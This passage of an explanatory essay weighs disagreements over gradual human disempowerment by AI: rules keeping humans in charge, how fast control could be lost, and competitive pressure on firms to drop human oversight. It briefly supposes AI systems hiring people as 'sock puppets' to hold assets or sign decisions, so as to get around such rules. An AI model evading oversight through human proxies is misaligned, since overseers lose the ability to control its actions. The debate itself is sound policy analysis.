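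Mowshowitz doubts that the measures would hold. AI systems could hire people as "sock puppets" to own assets or sign decisions for them. Human overseers might know that they judge worse than the AI and that their employer would replace them if they slowed it down. These are good objections to relying on such rules once AI is far ahead of people, but they are also reasons to introduce the rules sooner, while overseers can still tell good decisions from bad ones. Mowshowitz supports trying the tax, and sees some hope in asking a trustworthy AI that is smarter than people to work out a solution. But people may take irreversible steps while waiting for such a system.

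### What they would still disagree about

Even with clear wording, the two sides would still disagree about how fast the window closes. They also mean different things by "gradual". For Narayanan and Kapoor, it means decades. Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and cites Benjamin Todd's summary of the idea, which puts it at perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz also quotes a forecast by the AI researcher known as Davidad, from around the start of 2025, that an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five years, long before any physical catastrophe.

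The benefits agency needed four and a half years to notice a fault, decide what to do and go back. If a country needed as long, and could still go back at any time until adoption was complete, it could complete this process once during a seven-year transition and six times during a thirty-year one. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" could make the decisive moment come even earlier.

They would also disagree about whether AI will make harm easier or harder to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better detection and a growing share of workers to oversee AI. Kulveit and colleagues stress how slowly societies learn. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, and they are still learning. AI could produce subtler versions of each faster than people develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies". AI will probably speed up both the harms and the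 search for them, so the dispute is about which will speed up more. The answer may differ between fields. Software flaws leave evidence that a machine can check, but a change in what people believe or want may not look like damage to anyone.

The last disagreement is about how strongly competition pushes firms to give up human control, which depends on how much a firm loses by keeping people in charge. If human control adds 2% to a bank's costs, loyal customers or a modest tax could make up the difference. If it makes each decision ten times as expensive, only a strictly enforced law could preserve it.

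Narayanan and Kapoor expect the sacrifice to be small in many fields, because chance limits how well anyone can do and people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes this, citing the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI had overtaken the median public forecaster and was about 20% behind the best human forecasters. The institute projected that AI would catch up with them by mid-2027.

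Elsewhere, people were far from the limit. The same reply gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also cites chess, where a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone for years after computers overtook the best players. By about 2013, the person no longer improved the computer's play. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few important jobs resemble chess, while Kulveit and colleagues expect most important jobs to become like it.
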